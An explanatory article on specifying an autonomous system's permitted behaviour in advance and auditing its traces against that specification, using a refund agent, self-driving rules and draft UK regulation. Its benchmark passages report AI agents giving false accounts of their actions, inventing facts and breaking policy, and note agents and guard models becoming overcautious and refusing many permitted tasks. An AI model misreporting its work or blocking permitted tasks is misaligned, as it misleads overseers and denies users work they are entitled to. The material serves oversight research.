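# Specifying an autonomous system's permitted behaviour in advance and auditing its actions against it

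## What does it mean to fix a system's permitted behaviour in advance?

Fixing an automated system's permitted behaviour in advance means writing down, before deployment, what the system may, must and must not do, and keeping that text unchanged so that someone can later compare the system's actions with it. This matters most for systems that act without a person approving each step, such as AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email, databases or payment services), self-driving vehicles, trading algorithms and some medical software. When such a system causes a loss, people argue over whether it was allowed to act as it did, and the answer depends on what was written beforehand and which records of the event survive.

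### A refund agent

Suppose a retailer puts an AI agent on its customer-service chat and gives it a tool that pays refunds. The retailer's written rule is that the agent may refund up to £200 on an order less than 30 days old. This rule is the *specification*, the written statement, fixed before deployment, of what the system may, must and must not do. In a conversation, the agent looks up the customer, opens the order, perhaps reads the returns policy, pays or declines the refund, and writes a reply. The time-ordered sequence of those actions is a *trace*. A *log* is the record of the trace, and it may lack an action that happened. The harness, the software that runs the agent and makes its tool calls, usually writes the log. An *audit* checks the log against the specification after the event.

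A specification divides all possible traces into those it allows and those it does not, so the basic comparison has two possible results. Under the refund rule, a trace satisfies the specification when every refund in it is for at most £200 and on an order less than 30 days old. If one refund breaks either limit, the whole trace violates the specification, even if every other refund complies.

| What the agent did | Does the trace satisfy the rule? |
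|---|---|
| Refunded £200 on an order 29 days old | Yes, just inside both limits |
| Refunded £45 on an order 30 days old | No, the order is too old |
| Refused every request it received | Yes |
| Refunded £150 twice on one order 10 days old | It depends what "up to £200" means |

An agent that refuses every refund complies with the rule, because "may refund" only gives permission. A retailer that wants valid claims paid has to add that the agent "must" pay them. The two refunds of £150 show that the wording is also ambiguous. If the £200 limit applies to each payment, the trace complies; if it applies to each order, the agent has overpaid by £100. The retailer loses nothing by choosing a reading when it writes the rule, but once £300 has been paid out, someone has a financial stake in each reading.

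The payment tool itself may not enforce any of this. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk whose written procedure requires the agent to confirm eligibility before moving money. The desk's refund tool, like a real payment service, pays out even if nobody has checked the order's eligibility. Only a separate program, which compares the agent's steps with the written rules, marks the run as wrong.

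### Where the comparison comes from

Programmers have been stating what a program should do, separately from the program itself, for nearly as long as they have been programming. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law-review article by computer scientists and legal scholars, traces one form of this practice, the assertion, to Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann in 1947. An assertion is a statement placed in the code that should be true at that point and that halts the program if it is not. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare set out how to prove such properties. The article defines a specification in this tradition as the set of invariants a program should have, meaning facts that stay true whatever the input. To show why the maker's word is not enough, it cites a radiation-therapy machine that was approved based on its manufacturer's claims, after which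 a subtle software bug led to six accidents and three deaths.

Proof of this kind needs a program that an analyst can take apart, or at least a faithful model of it. Runtime verification, a field that took its name from a workshop in 2001 and owes much of its early work to NASA's Ames Research Center, does without either. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define it as the discipline concerned with checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. They write ⟦φ⟧ for the set of executions that a property φ allows. The check is then whether the observed execution w belongs to that set:

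w ∈ ⟦φ⟧

Model checking, the older technique from which the field grew, has a much larger job: it must establish that every execution the system could produce lies in ⟦φ⟧. Nobody has a usable model of everything a language model with a payment tool might do, so an auditor can hope to finish only the smaller job. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) makes the general point that when no reliable model of a black-box system exists, an observer has only its executions to go on.

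A monitor, which performs the check, can work online while the system runs or offline on recorded executions. An audit is the offline kind. Halfway through a chat, an agent that has paid nothing over £200 may still do so, so Leucker and Schallhart insist on an "inconclusive" value in addition to true and false. Once the chat has ended, the agent's actions are settled, but the record of them may be incomplete. If the log lacks the order date, the claim that the agent kept to its rule is undecidable, which is a separate verdict from supported and contradicted.

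Leucker and Schallhart described software services as autonomous agents acting under contracts between separate parties. They considered the agents' combined behaviour nearly impossible to analyse in advance, and they wanted a way to check whether each party had kept to what it agreed.

### Why the text has to come before the action

Suppose the retailer never wrote its limit down. The agent pays £260 to a customer who returned an empty box, and the retailer, seeking compensation from the agent's supplier, says the limit was £200. A month later, another customer complains that the agent refused her £260 after paying a friend the same sum, and the retailer says it always allowed exceptions for regular customers. Each account is consistent with the events it explains, and even a complete log of the agent's actions could refute neither, because there is no earlier written rule to compare the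 log with.

Kroll and colleagues use "procedural regularity" to mean that an authority made each decision under an announced set of rules, consistently applied. This requires the authority to specify its policy in full, and reliably record it, before it knows whom the decisions will affect. Otherwise it could shape the policy to disadvantage a particular person. Their test case is the US State Department's Diversity Visa Lottery. An operator free to rerun the computerised draw could repeat it until it produced the winners they wanted, and reading the source code later would not reveal this. An authority can fix a written rule in advance by publishing a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that it can later use to prove the document has not changed.

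A rule written to fit one incident can condemn a good deal of conduct that nobody had objected to, even when it is written in good faith. Mohammadi's rule checker missed all 50 runs in which the agent fetched the order a second time when it should have read the returns policy. Mohammadi then wrote an extra rule about the required sequence of steps. It caught all 50 and raised no false alarms on the correct runs, which came from a fixed script. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 runs by an actual agent that the original rules had passed. Mohammadi kept the late rule out of the reported baseline, but an operator with a loss to explain has less reason to be so careful.

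Fixing a system's permitted behaviour in advance takes more than fixing the wording of the rule. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, asks for four things to be specified before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the matter and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. In Zhao's worked example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email". The checkable version covers only emails with attachments, in one month, under one version of the policy, and it lets a single approval cover a batch. These limits are reasonable if the firm declares them before the audit, but they would look like excuses if it added them after an email turned up that seemed to contradict its claim.

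Writing the rules early has drawbacks. Laws and public policies are often vague on purpose, as Kroll and colleagues point out, but software needs exact instructions, and someone who must write exact rules in advance will get some later cases wrong. An operator who expects an audit also has a motive to write loosely. "The agent may issue refunds where appropriate" allows almost anything, so hardly any trace could contradict it. Zhao rejects claims like "our agent is safe" for this reason, before looking at any records. An early text can therefore still be useless, though an insurer or a court can at least see that the operator chose the vague wording before the loss. The operator can also change the text later. If the retailer raises its refund limit from £200 to £250 next spring, the £200 limit still applies to refunds it paid before then.

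### Permitted behaviour and required outcomes

"No more than x crashes per million miles" sets a target for a total, so a single journey will rarely satisfy or violate it. The count leaves out a car that runs a red light without hitting anyone, but includes a crash in which another driver hits a car that was obeying every rule. Unlike behavioural rules, outcome targets can capture harm that no rule-writer foresaw. But they are little help to an insurer who needs to know whether a particular car was driving within the limits its manufacturer had set on a particular evening.

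An agent can complete a task while breaking the rules it was given. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined results on τ-bench, a widely used benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers and are scored mainly on whether they reach the right end state. Three models released in 2025 attempted each task four times. Between 27% and 78% of their successes involved a violation, such as a broken policy, an invented fact or a false account of what the agent had done. The models completed between 18% and 58% of tasks on all four attempts, but only between 2% and 24% when attempts with violations were counted as failures.

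Those figures are rough. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models tested. The tally includes lapses such as an unanswered question, which a narrow specification might not forbid, and a manual review found faults in the benchmark's own task definitions. Newer models may well do better, but the distinction holds whatever the rate. At Mohammadi's simulated desk, a correct refund without the eligibility check produces the same reply to the customer as a correct refund with it. A language model that read only the request and the reply flagged such runs exactly as often as the correct runs they came from. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all the faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs.

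Sometimes the law dictates the steps. *CXBench* (2026), a set of 120 customer-service tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and other fields, draws on requirements such as US Regulation E. Under that regulation, a bank that wants written confirmation of an error reported orally must tell the customer so, and say where to send it, when it receives the oral report. An agent that opens the dispute correctly but omits this information breaks the rule, even though it reaches the right end state.

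### Three questions that disputes run together

Whether a system followed its specification, whether the specification was good, and who must pay are separate questions. If the refund agent pays £190 for a ten-day-old order and the customer has sent back a box of stones, the agent has followed its rule. But the rule was poor because it let the agent pay before anyone had opened the parcel, and the retailer bears the loss unless it can find the customer. The agent also follows its rule if it refuses a refund on a broken kettle on day 31, but the retailer still owes the money because consumer law gives the buyer longer. If the agent pays £210 for a coat that arrived torn, it has broken its rule, even though any manager would have approved the refund and perhaps nobody owes any money as a result.

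Comparing a trace with the written rules shows only whether the system complied with them. Engineers call this verification, and they call checking whether the rules meet people's needs validation. Kroll and colleagues warn that applying a rule consistently does not make it good policy. A system can also pass every check because the rules are incomplete. Mohammadi's checker passed all 50 runs in which the agent's reply contained an invented promise, because none of its eight rules covered the text of the reply. Courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when their chatbots invent answers that sound like company policy, according to *Courts to Companies* (2026), from the payments news outlet PYMNTS.

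Separate rules govern payment, and Zhao states that a verdict on whether a system followed a stated policy does not by itself decide legal compliance or liability. The question of who pays can also arise while compliance is still unknown. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes how a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper had authorised.

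The parties to a dispute give these questions different weight. The developer, which builds the agent or the vehicle, wants to show that a failure fell outside what it promised. The deployer, here the retailer, often sets the limits and may also hold the log. A regulator can demand to see both before anyone suffers a loss. An insurer relies on a description of the system to set the premium, and has reason to go back to that description when a claim arrives. The injured person, perhaps a customer or a pedestrian, did not help write the specification and may learn of it only during the dispute. A court may have to decide who pays based on a text that nobody wrote for litigation.

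All of them need an account of what the system did before they can argue about the rest. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) say an auditor must find out what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They argue that nobody can answer these questions confidently for most deployed agent systems, because the logs often omit retries, approvals and handovers between agents, and the records that do exist are seldom mechanically checkable against a policy or protected against undetected changes.

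## In what forms can permitted behaviour be written?

Operators usually begin by specifying permitted behaviour in prose. Engineers can restate parts of it as a list of permitted tools, an access policy, a contract, a formula over the whole trace, or a limit on how often something may go wrong. Stricter forms let a program do more of the audit, and they require the author to settle questions that the prose left open, such as whether the retailer's £200 limit applies to each payment or to each order.

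### Prose and tool lists

Prose can express anything that a reader can understand. The retailer can write "up to £200 on an order less than 30 days old", but also ask the agent to be courteous or to make allowances for bereaved customers. AI laboratories' published documents on how their models should behave are mostly prose too. But a program cannot check prose directly, so a person or a language model has to interpret it in each case. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) object in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that the verdicts of language-model judges are partly random and hard to reproduce. If each side in a dispute runs its own judge, the two judges may therefore disagree.

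Many agents have little more than prose behind them. *Behavioral Code*, a paper about research agents that run unattended for hours, describes a prompt plus a tool list as the nearest thing to a specification in many current systems. For the refund agent, the list might look like this:

```
tools:   find_customer, get_order, read_policy, refund, reply
refund:  amount from 0.01 to 200
```

A program can check every call against this list using only the call itself. The list stops the agent from deleting an account or paying £201. It cannot enforce the 30-day limit, because the refund call includes an amount and an order number but no date. It also cannot make the agent read the returns policy first or pay a valid claim.

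### Access policies and event rules

An access-policy language adds conditions. The author states who may do what, to which object and in what circumstances, and a program called a policy engine answers each request with "permit" or "deny". Cedar and Rego are two languages of this kind. In simplified form, the refund rule becomes:

```
permit refund_agent to refund an order
when amount <= 200 and order.age_in_days < 30
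```

The engine can now apply the 30-day limit, but only if another system supplies the order's age. All its decisions depend on the facts sent with the request.

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, argue that authorisation does not cover every condition on an agent's actions. An agent may hold a valid permission to pay refunds up to a limit, yet the authorisation system cannot determine whether a particular refund needs a manager's approval, requires the customer's consent or falls in a period when the firm has suspended refunds. The argument works well against simple permission tokens but is weaker against a full policy engine, which could enforce a suspension if it had the dates.

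The AgentBound design checks two further sets of rules before each action: the owner's signed instructions, and the website's description of what the action does and whether it is reversible. Each check returns permit, review or deny, and the strictest result applies. A £150 refund within the agent's permission could therefore still go to a manager for review. The manager's approval could not raise the £200 ceiling, because it satisfies only the owner's review rule.

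AgentSpec, from Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, attaches rules to events. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and an intervention:

```
rule @refund_too_large
trigger refund
check amount_over(200)
enforce stop
end
```

The intervention happens only if all the conditions under "check" are true, so the retailer needs a separate rule for orders that are too old. A rule can stop the agent, prompt the user to approve the action, make the agent reconsider or run a substitute action.

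These rules are easy to read, but much of their meaning depends on code and data outside them. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, and the rule requires confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member. A short program determines who counts as family. To tell whether the agent should have asked for confirmation, an auditor needs the rule, that program and the list of relatives as it stood on the day.

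### Contracts for tools and sessions

Bertrand Meyer's "design by contract" approach to software attaches two conditions to a piece of code. A precondition must hold before the code runs, and a postcondition must hold afterwards. A contract for the refund tool could be:

```
refund(order, amount)
  before:  0 < amount <= 200, and the order is under 30 days old
  after:   the service returns a confirmation number,
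           and the payment equals the amount requested
```

A program can check both the precondition and the postcondition if it has access to the call and the result. Unlike a permission, the postcondition covers what the service does in response to the call. If the agent requests £150 and the payment service sends £1,500, the service, not the agent, has broken the contract.

Soteria, from He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, combines tool contracts with rules about the order of calls. For example, an airline agent may cancel a booking only after checking that the passenger has not already flown:

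∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.booking = c.booking ∧ c′.result = true

One rule allows a cancellation only if an earlier check on the same booking returned "true". Another requires refund amounts to come from the booking record, which excludes figures the agent made up. The agent must write a plan before it acts, and an automated verifier tests every path through the plan against the rules. In one example, the plan looks up the booking, confirms that the customer made it within the last 24 hours and cancels it. The verifier rejects this plan before any tool runs because it lacks the required check for flown flights.

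*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) extends the contract from one tool to a whole session. The contract lists preconditions for starting the session, invariants that must hold in every state, constraints on every action, and recovery steps. The agent must never breach a hard constraint, but it may breach a soft one if it soon repairs the lapse. The £200 limit would be a hard constraint, and a polite tone would be a soft one.

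Contracts can also limit what an agent consumes. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) sets budgets for time and computing resources, and an agent that delegates work must keep its helpers within its own budget. A program can easily count this consumption, but stopping a model mid-step would require support from the model's provider.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes a contract that business owners and engineers can both read. It lists what the agent must do, what it must not do, and when it must abstain, ask for clarification or hand over to a person. Rules keep their numbers permanently, so an old log entry that cites rule R04 still makes sense after a revision. Code checks the exact rules and a language model grades the rest. An inconclusive grade on a safety rule counts as a failure.

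Song's contract distinguishes a failed lookup from a verified value, and when a lookup fails, the agent may only abstain or escalate. Without this rule, if the retailer's order lookup failed and the program filled the blank with zero, the order would appear to be zero days old and the agent would pay.

### Temporal logic over traces

Soteria's rule about cancellations depends on what happened earlier in the trace. Temporal logic is a general notation for such rules. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, uses a version designed for traces that end, in which each position is one action by the agent:

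- **X p** ("next"): p holds at the next action.
- **F p** ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later action.
- **G p** ("always"): p holds now and at every later action.
- **p U q** ("until"): q holds at some action, and p holds at every action before it.

The retailer could now write three rules:

```
ORDER:   (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund
LIMIT:   G (refund → (amount ≤ 200 ∧ age < 30))
NOTICE:  G (refund → F confirm)
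```

ORDER forbids any refund before an eligibility check. "Until" requires the check to happen at some point, so without the second half of ORDER, an agent that only answered a question about opening hours would break the rule. LIMIT is the original refund rule, and NOTICE requires the agent to confirm each refund to the customer.

Suppose the agent looks up an order, checks its eligibility, refunds £150 and confirms the payment. The order is ten days old. A program evaluates the rules as follows:

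| Action | ORDER | LIMIT | NOTICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up order | True so far, as there is no refund yet | True so far | True so far |
| 2. Check eligibility | True for good | True so far | True so far |
| 3. Refund £150 | True for good | True so far: 150 ≤ 200 and 10 < 30 | False so far, as a confirmation is due |
| 4. Confirm to customer | True for good | True so far | True so far |
| Session ends | True | True | True |

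If the agent swaps the second and third actions, ORDER becomes false at the refund, and the later check cannot make it true again. Each call in the swapped trace is still acceptable on its own. Xiao and colleagues built four violations of this type, based on order, history or a count. Their monitor detected all four, but a guard that checks each call in isolation would miss them all.

A formula can have loopholes, as prose can. An agent that checks order A and then refunds order B satisfies ORDER, because the formula doesn't require the check and the refund to be for the same order. Soteria's cancellation rule avoids this by requiring the same booking number in both calls, and ContrAgent has a similar matching test that an author can add.

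The two refunds of £150 on one order also satisfy LIMIT, which checks each payment separately. If the retailer meant £200 per order, it needs another rule, G (total refunded on this order ≤ 200), which the second payment violates. ContrAgent can keep running totals, but each counter covers only one session. A customer who collects £150 on Monday and £150 on Tuesday would exceed the limit undetected unless the agent's tools reported earlier refunds.

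### Why an unfinished trace may have no final verdict

Just after the refund in the example, ORDER already has its final verdict, because no later action can change it. The other two rules are still inconclusive, in Leucker and Schallhart's terms. Xiao and colleagues split that value into "true so far" and "false so far". LIMIT is true so far, while NOTICE is false so far and needs one message to become true. When the session ends, each rule's current value becomes final.

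The difference affects what a monitor can prevent. It can block a £210 refund, because that call would make LIMIT permanently false, but it cannot catch the agent failing to send a confirmation, because the agent might still send one later. ContrAgent reminds the agent of any outstanding duty at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still doesn't fulfil it.

An author who writes "eventually" must therefore define when a session ends, since a customer may leave the chat open overnight. The retailer could end the session after an hour of silence, or replace "eventually" with a deadline, such as confirmation within the agent's next two actions. Without either, an operator can keep saying that the confirmation was still to come.

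### A following distance in numbers

Traffic codes commonly tell drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to avoid hitting it if it brakes suddenly. For illustration, a simple formal version could be:

G ((following ∧ ¬recent_cut_in) → gap ≥ safe)

That is, whenever the car is following another vehicle, and nobody has just cut in between them, the gap must be at least the safe distance. A program still cannot check this until someone defines "safe". Basic braking physics gives one definition:

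safe = v·t + v²/(2b) − u²/(2a)

Here v is the car's own speed, u is the speed of the vehicle in front, and t is the reaction time. The car can brake at b, and the vehicle in front may brake at a. If both travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with a reaction time of 1 second, b = 6 m/s² and a = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 25 + 52 − 39, or about 38 metres. With a reaction time of half a second and equal braking, it is 12.5 metres, so a car following at 30 metres complies with the rule under these values but not under the first set.

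| Legal wording | What the author has to supply |
|---|---|
| "the vehicle in front" | Which lane, and how far ahead to look |
| "brakes suddenly" | The other vehicle's deceleration, here 8 m/s² |
| "far enough" | The car's own reaction time and braking, here 1 second and 6 m/s² |
| Nothing about cut-ins | How long the car has to restore the gap, perhaps 3 seconds |

Working systems may use cruder rules. Wang and colleagues give a collision rule for Apollo, a self-driving software system. When a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead, the rule sets the following distance to 10 metres, the yielding distance to 15 and the overtaking distance to 20. The if-then rule has no temporal operators and uses the same 10 metres at every speed, although a car travelling at 90 km/h covers that distance in 0.4 seconds.

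Even a law that contains a number can leave work for the author. One of their test scenarios involves a vehicle that breaks the law by exceeding 30 km/h in fog or rain. The formula is short:

G ((fog ∨ rain) → speed ≤ 30)

When a rule mentions fog or rain, someone has to decide how low visibility must be to count as fog and whether drizzle counts as rain. Manufacturers face the same choice when they state weather limits in an operational design domain, the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work.

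### Assumptions and guarantees

An agent depends on other systems that can fail. An *assume-guarantee contract* separates what the agent's environment must provide from what the agent must then do. For the refund agent, the assumption A could be that the order system returns a date for every order. The guarantee G could be that the agent refunds at most £200, and only when that date is less than 30 days old. The agent satisfies the contract when A → G holds, so it breaks the contract only if A is true and G is false.

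| Order system returned a date? | Agent kept to the limits? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No breach |
| Yes | No | The agent broke its guarantee |
| No | Yes or no | The assumption failed, so the contract records no breach by the agent |

ContrAgent reports failed assumptions separately from broken guarantees, so an investigator knows whether to look first at the agent or at its surroundings. But as the bottom row of the table shows, an agent that pays out £5,000 while the order system is down has not broken this contract. The retailer can make such a payout a violation by putting the £200 limit in a separate contract with no assumption, or by adding Song's rule that the agent must abstain when a lookup fails.

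Whoever writes the assumptions has a good deal of power over later disputes. A supplier might propose the assumption "customers describe their purchases truthfully", which would shift the blame for nearly every bad refund to someone else. Xiao and colleagues check that each assumption can be satisfied and that the contracts in a set do not conflict, but a self-serving assumption can pass both checks.

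Some assumptions also cannot be tested from the trace. It can show that the order system returned 3 March as the purchase date, but not that the customer bought the kettle that day. Checking the date requires evidence from outside the agent's own record.

### Limits stated as probabilities

Language models vary from run to run, so an operator may prefer to promise something about many sessions together, such as no refund over £200 in at least 99% of them. Bhardwaj calls the general form *(p, δ, k)-satisfaction*. Over a session of T steps that starts with its preconditions met, an agent satisfies a contract if both of these hold:

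1. With probability at least p, it keeps every hard constraint at every step.
2. With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints it is keeping falls below 1 − δ, the share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Suppose p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, and there are ten soft constraints. At step 5 the agent's reply has the wrong tone and is too long, so it meets only eight of the ten. This share of 0.8 is below the required 0.9, and the agent has until step 8 to get back to nine. If it does so at step 7, the session still complies. If it then pays £210 at step 9, the session fails the hard condition whatever happens afterwards. The agent still satisfies the contract if such failures affect no more than 5% of sessions in the long run.

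Small error rates add up over a session. Bhardwaj considers an agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99, for 100 steps, with errors independent of one another. The chance of a session without a single violation is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

or 36.6%. Now suppose the agent repairs 95% of its violations in time. The chance that it leaves none unrepaired is at least

1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95

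The two figures that Bhardwaj presents as a move from unreliable to deployable measure different things. The 36.6% is the chance of no violation, while the 95% allows violations that the agent later repairs. An agent may be able to repair a rude reply by apologising, but it may never recover money sent to a stranger, so it has to avoid breaking the £200 limit in the first place. To reach the 0.99 probability that Bhardwaj suggests for safety-critical uses, over 100 steps, it could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

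The assumption of independent errors also matters when one agent checks another. In a follow-up, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When the two agents used the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks on which either failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap significantly.

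Suppose the retailer has a second copy of its model review every refund, and each copy makes a mistake on 1% of refunds. If their mistakes were independent, both would make one on 0.01% of refunds. If instead the 90% overlap held at these lower error rates, which the experiment did not test, both would make a mistake on about 0.95% of refunds, roughly 95 times as many.

Bhardwaj also sets limits on drift, a gradual change in how an agent behaves. The drift score combines the share of broken constraints with a measure of how far the agent's mix of actions has moved from its mix in a reference period. It could show that the refund agent has begun to approve far more claims, even though each refund is within the rules. The retailer would have to choose the reference period in advance, as with the rules.

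A program can check each session against the hard and soft constraints, but a single session cannot prove or disprove the promised probability. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate that telling a 95% reliable agent from an 85% reliable one, with a 5% risk of error, takes about 184 sessions if the tester fixes the number in advance. A method that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough takes about 58. A promise in this form is little help to a customer who has been wrongly refused once, but it may be useful to an insurer that covers thousands of sessions.

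### How four of the systems performed

| System | What the author writes | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Triggers, conditions and interventions | Risky coding tasks, household robot tasks and eight driving scenarios | Caught over 90% of unsafe code, prevented every hazardous robot task and kept all eight drives lawful |
| ContrAgent | Temporal rules with assumptions and guarantees | 280 customer-service tasks, plus three sets of recorded runs | Agents completed 90% of permitted tasks, and the monitor stopped 98% of forbidden ones |
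| Soteria | Tool contracts and rules about sequences of calls | 207 tasks with each of four models | No rule violations, and 9% to 90% of tasks completed depending on the model and task set |
| Agentic Behavior Engineering | Numbered rules on what to do, avoid and leave undecided | Three cases with no language model | Correct in all three, where ordinary code was wrong in one |

ContrAgent's live test gives the clearest comparison between prose and enforced rules. With no written procedure, the agent completed 91% of permitted tasks but held back on only 32% of forbidden ones. With the procedure in its prompt, it held back on 94% of forbidden tasks but became overcautious and completed only 64% of permitted ones. A second language model acting as guard stopped 98% of forbidden tasks but let the agent complete only 24% of permitted ones. With a weaker model, the prompt stopped only 45% of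 forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%.

Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded runs from 23 models through the same rules. The rules caught about 75% of the unsafe runs, and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models. Correcting the most influential reading from the log would have raised the catch rate by only 0.3 percentage points. Most misses came from requirements the rules did not cover. The replay is closer to an audit than the live test is, and it suggests that a good deal of unsafe behaviour can go undetected even when an audit finds no violations.

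Soteria's perfect record also needs careful interpretation, because its monitor blocks any call that would break one of its formulas, and He and colleagues counted violations of those same formulas. Zero violations therefore shows that the monitor worked, but not that the formulas captured the airline's policy. The researchers corrected some wrongly written rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. Writing the rules took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks, which needed 24, 33 and 41 formulas.

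The completion rates are better evidence for Soteria. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 90.4% of retail tasks without a violation, against 46.5% for the best alternative. The alternatives included AgentSpec and Bhardwaj's contracts, which had no verified plan to guide the agent after a blocked call. However, Soteria completed fewer than one in five long file-handling tasks with any model. Airline tasks with Opus also cost about $0.80 each, compared with $0.32 for the unguarded agent.

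Wang and colleagues wrote AgentSpec's coding rules from the test set's descriptions of the risks, so those results show that the language can express known dangers but are weaker evidence that it can cover unforeseen ones. All 24 programs that the rules flagged for unsafe handling of stored data turned out to be harmless. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of risky code but kept the vehicle within the law on only five of the eight drives.

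Song reports no score for an AI agent. The three cases use a small program that allocates electrical power between two sites. When one site's record was missing, ordinary code treated its capacity as zero and reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts, while the version that followed the contract reported insufficient evidence. Song's other example uses invented numbers to show how a release test would work when a new prompt raises an agent's overall score but lets personal data through.

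A compliance rate can depend heavily on a single rule. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded customer-service runs against 37 rules from the written policies. Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, completed between 25% and 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the type of service. When every attempt also had to follow the rules, the rate was 0% for every type. Nearly all of the model's successful runs had broken a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the rates for the three types of service rose to 59%, 26% and 19%.

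## What do regulators require to be declared and recorded?

Regulators expect a company that wants to put a driverless car on a public road to declare in advance where and when the car will drive itself, and new United Nations rules will also require a recorder in the vehicle. The EU's AI Act will impose similar but looser duties on some other systems, and trading firms have had stricter ones for years. The retailer, by contrast, can write its refund rule however it likes or leave it unwritten.

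### The operational design domain

Under the UN rules as drafted in January 2026, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must describe its driving system's operational design domain. The description covers geographic limits, the type and condition of the roads, their speed limits, the weather and lighting, and the other road users and traffic that the system will meet. An invented example for a motorway system might look like this:

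```
roads:    motorways inside the mapped area
speed:    up to 110 km/h
weather:  no snow; visibility at least 150 metres
light:    day or night
traffic:  no pedestrians or cyclists on the carriageway
```

The operational design domain specifies when the system may drive but almost nothing about how. A car can tailgate on a clear motorway within its domain, or drive faultlessly through snow that its manufacturer excluded. After a crash, an investigator therefore has to determine separately whether the system should have been driving and whether it drove properly.

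The first two lines of the example are easy to check if the car's position and speed were recorded. Visibility is harder to check, because it may be 150 metres for a camera but not for a person at the roadside, and the text doesn't specify which measurement counts.

The last line raises a different problem, because the manufacturer can't keep pedestrians off a motorway. Suppose a driver whose van has broken down walks into the car's lane. On one reading, the car has just left its domain, so the manufacturer promised nothing about what happens next. The line then becomes an assumption, as in an assume-guarantee contract, and it excuses a failure to brake when braking matters most. The draft UN rules give a regulator some grounds for rejecting this reading, because they also set general duties, including that the system must detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its driving.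 A manufacturer still has a commercial reason to describe a wide domain to customers and a legal reason to describe a narrow one to regulators, so it helps that customers and regulators have to work from the same text.

### Britain's self-driving test

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to decide, before a vehicle goes into use, whether it can drive itself. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published on 17 June, sets out the process. *Type approval* checks the vehicle against technical and safety standards. *Authorisation* then determines whether it can drive safely and legally on British roads without a driver. Once the vehicle is in use, regulators can demand safety data and impose sanctions.

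Authorisation depends on the *self-driving test*, which has two parts. The vehicle must have been designed or adapted with the intention that one of its features will let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally using that feature.

"Safely" needs more explanation, and the Act tells the Secretary of State for Transport to supply it in a statement of safety principles. The minister must have particular regard to the statement when authorising a vehicle, and must assess the performance of the whole self-driving fleet against it every year. The June draft contains ten principles. In shortened form, self-driving vehicles should:

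1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. keep control of the vehicle at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety in Great Britain for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. operate autonomously only within the limits for which their makers designed them
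10. take account of the particular territory where they will operate

These principles are rules of different kinds. An auditor can check part of the first with a speed record and a map. The fifth and seventh require judgement about a particular manoeuvre. The sixth is an outcome target for the whole country rather than a behaviour. The tenth is partly about evidence. A maker that compares its vehicle with human drivers should use data from comparable places and from drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

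The ninth principle would bring the operational design domain into British law if it survives consultation. Under the draft, a vehicle must recognise its own limits and have a strategy for when it risks exceeding them. So a car that drives into fog has not necessarily failed if it notices and stops safely. But the manufacturer defines the domain, and a vague definition would make the principle nearly impossible to breach. The consultation is also inconsistent about which limits it means. Its commentary refers to the limits of the vehicle's authorisation, in geography and capability, while the principle refers to the limits of its design. If a regulator authorised a car only for Leeds but its maker had designed it for all of northern England, a trip to York would exceed the limits of its authorisation but not those of its design.

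The draft does not cover the moment when the vehicle hands control back to a person, and it has no principle on explainability, installing software updates or cooperating with investigations. The department expects to deal with these elsewhere in the regime, for example through the conditions it attaches to an authorisation. The June text is a consultation draft, so its wording has no legal effect until the Secretary of State issues a final statement.

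### Why the draft has no collision target

Some participants in the department's earlier research wanted a numerical standard instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department refused, partly because it must decide on a vehicle before the vehicle is in general use, and collision statistics arrive afterwards. Britain has no large self-driving fleet, and the department expects that for some years trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results. A fair benchmark is also hard to set because some roads are more dangerous than others and some police forces have had trouble collecting collision data.

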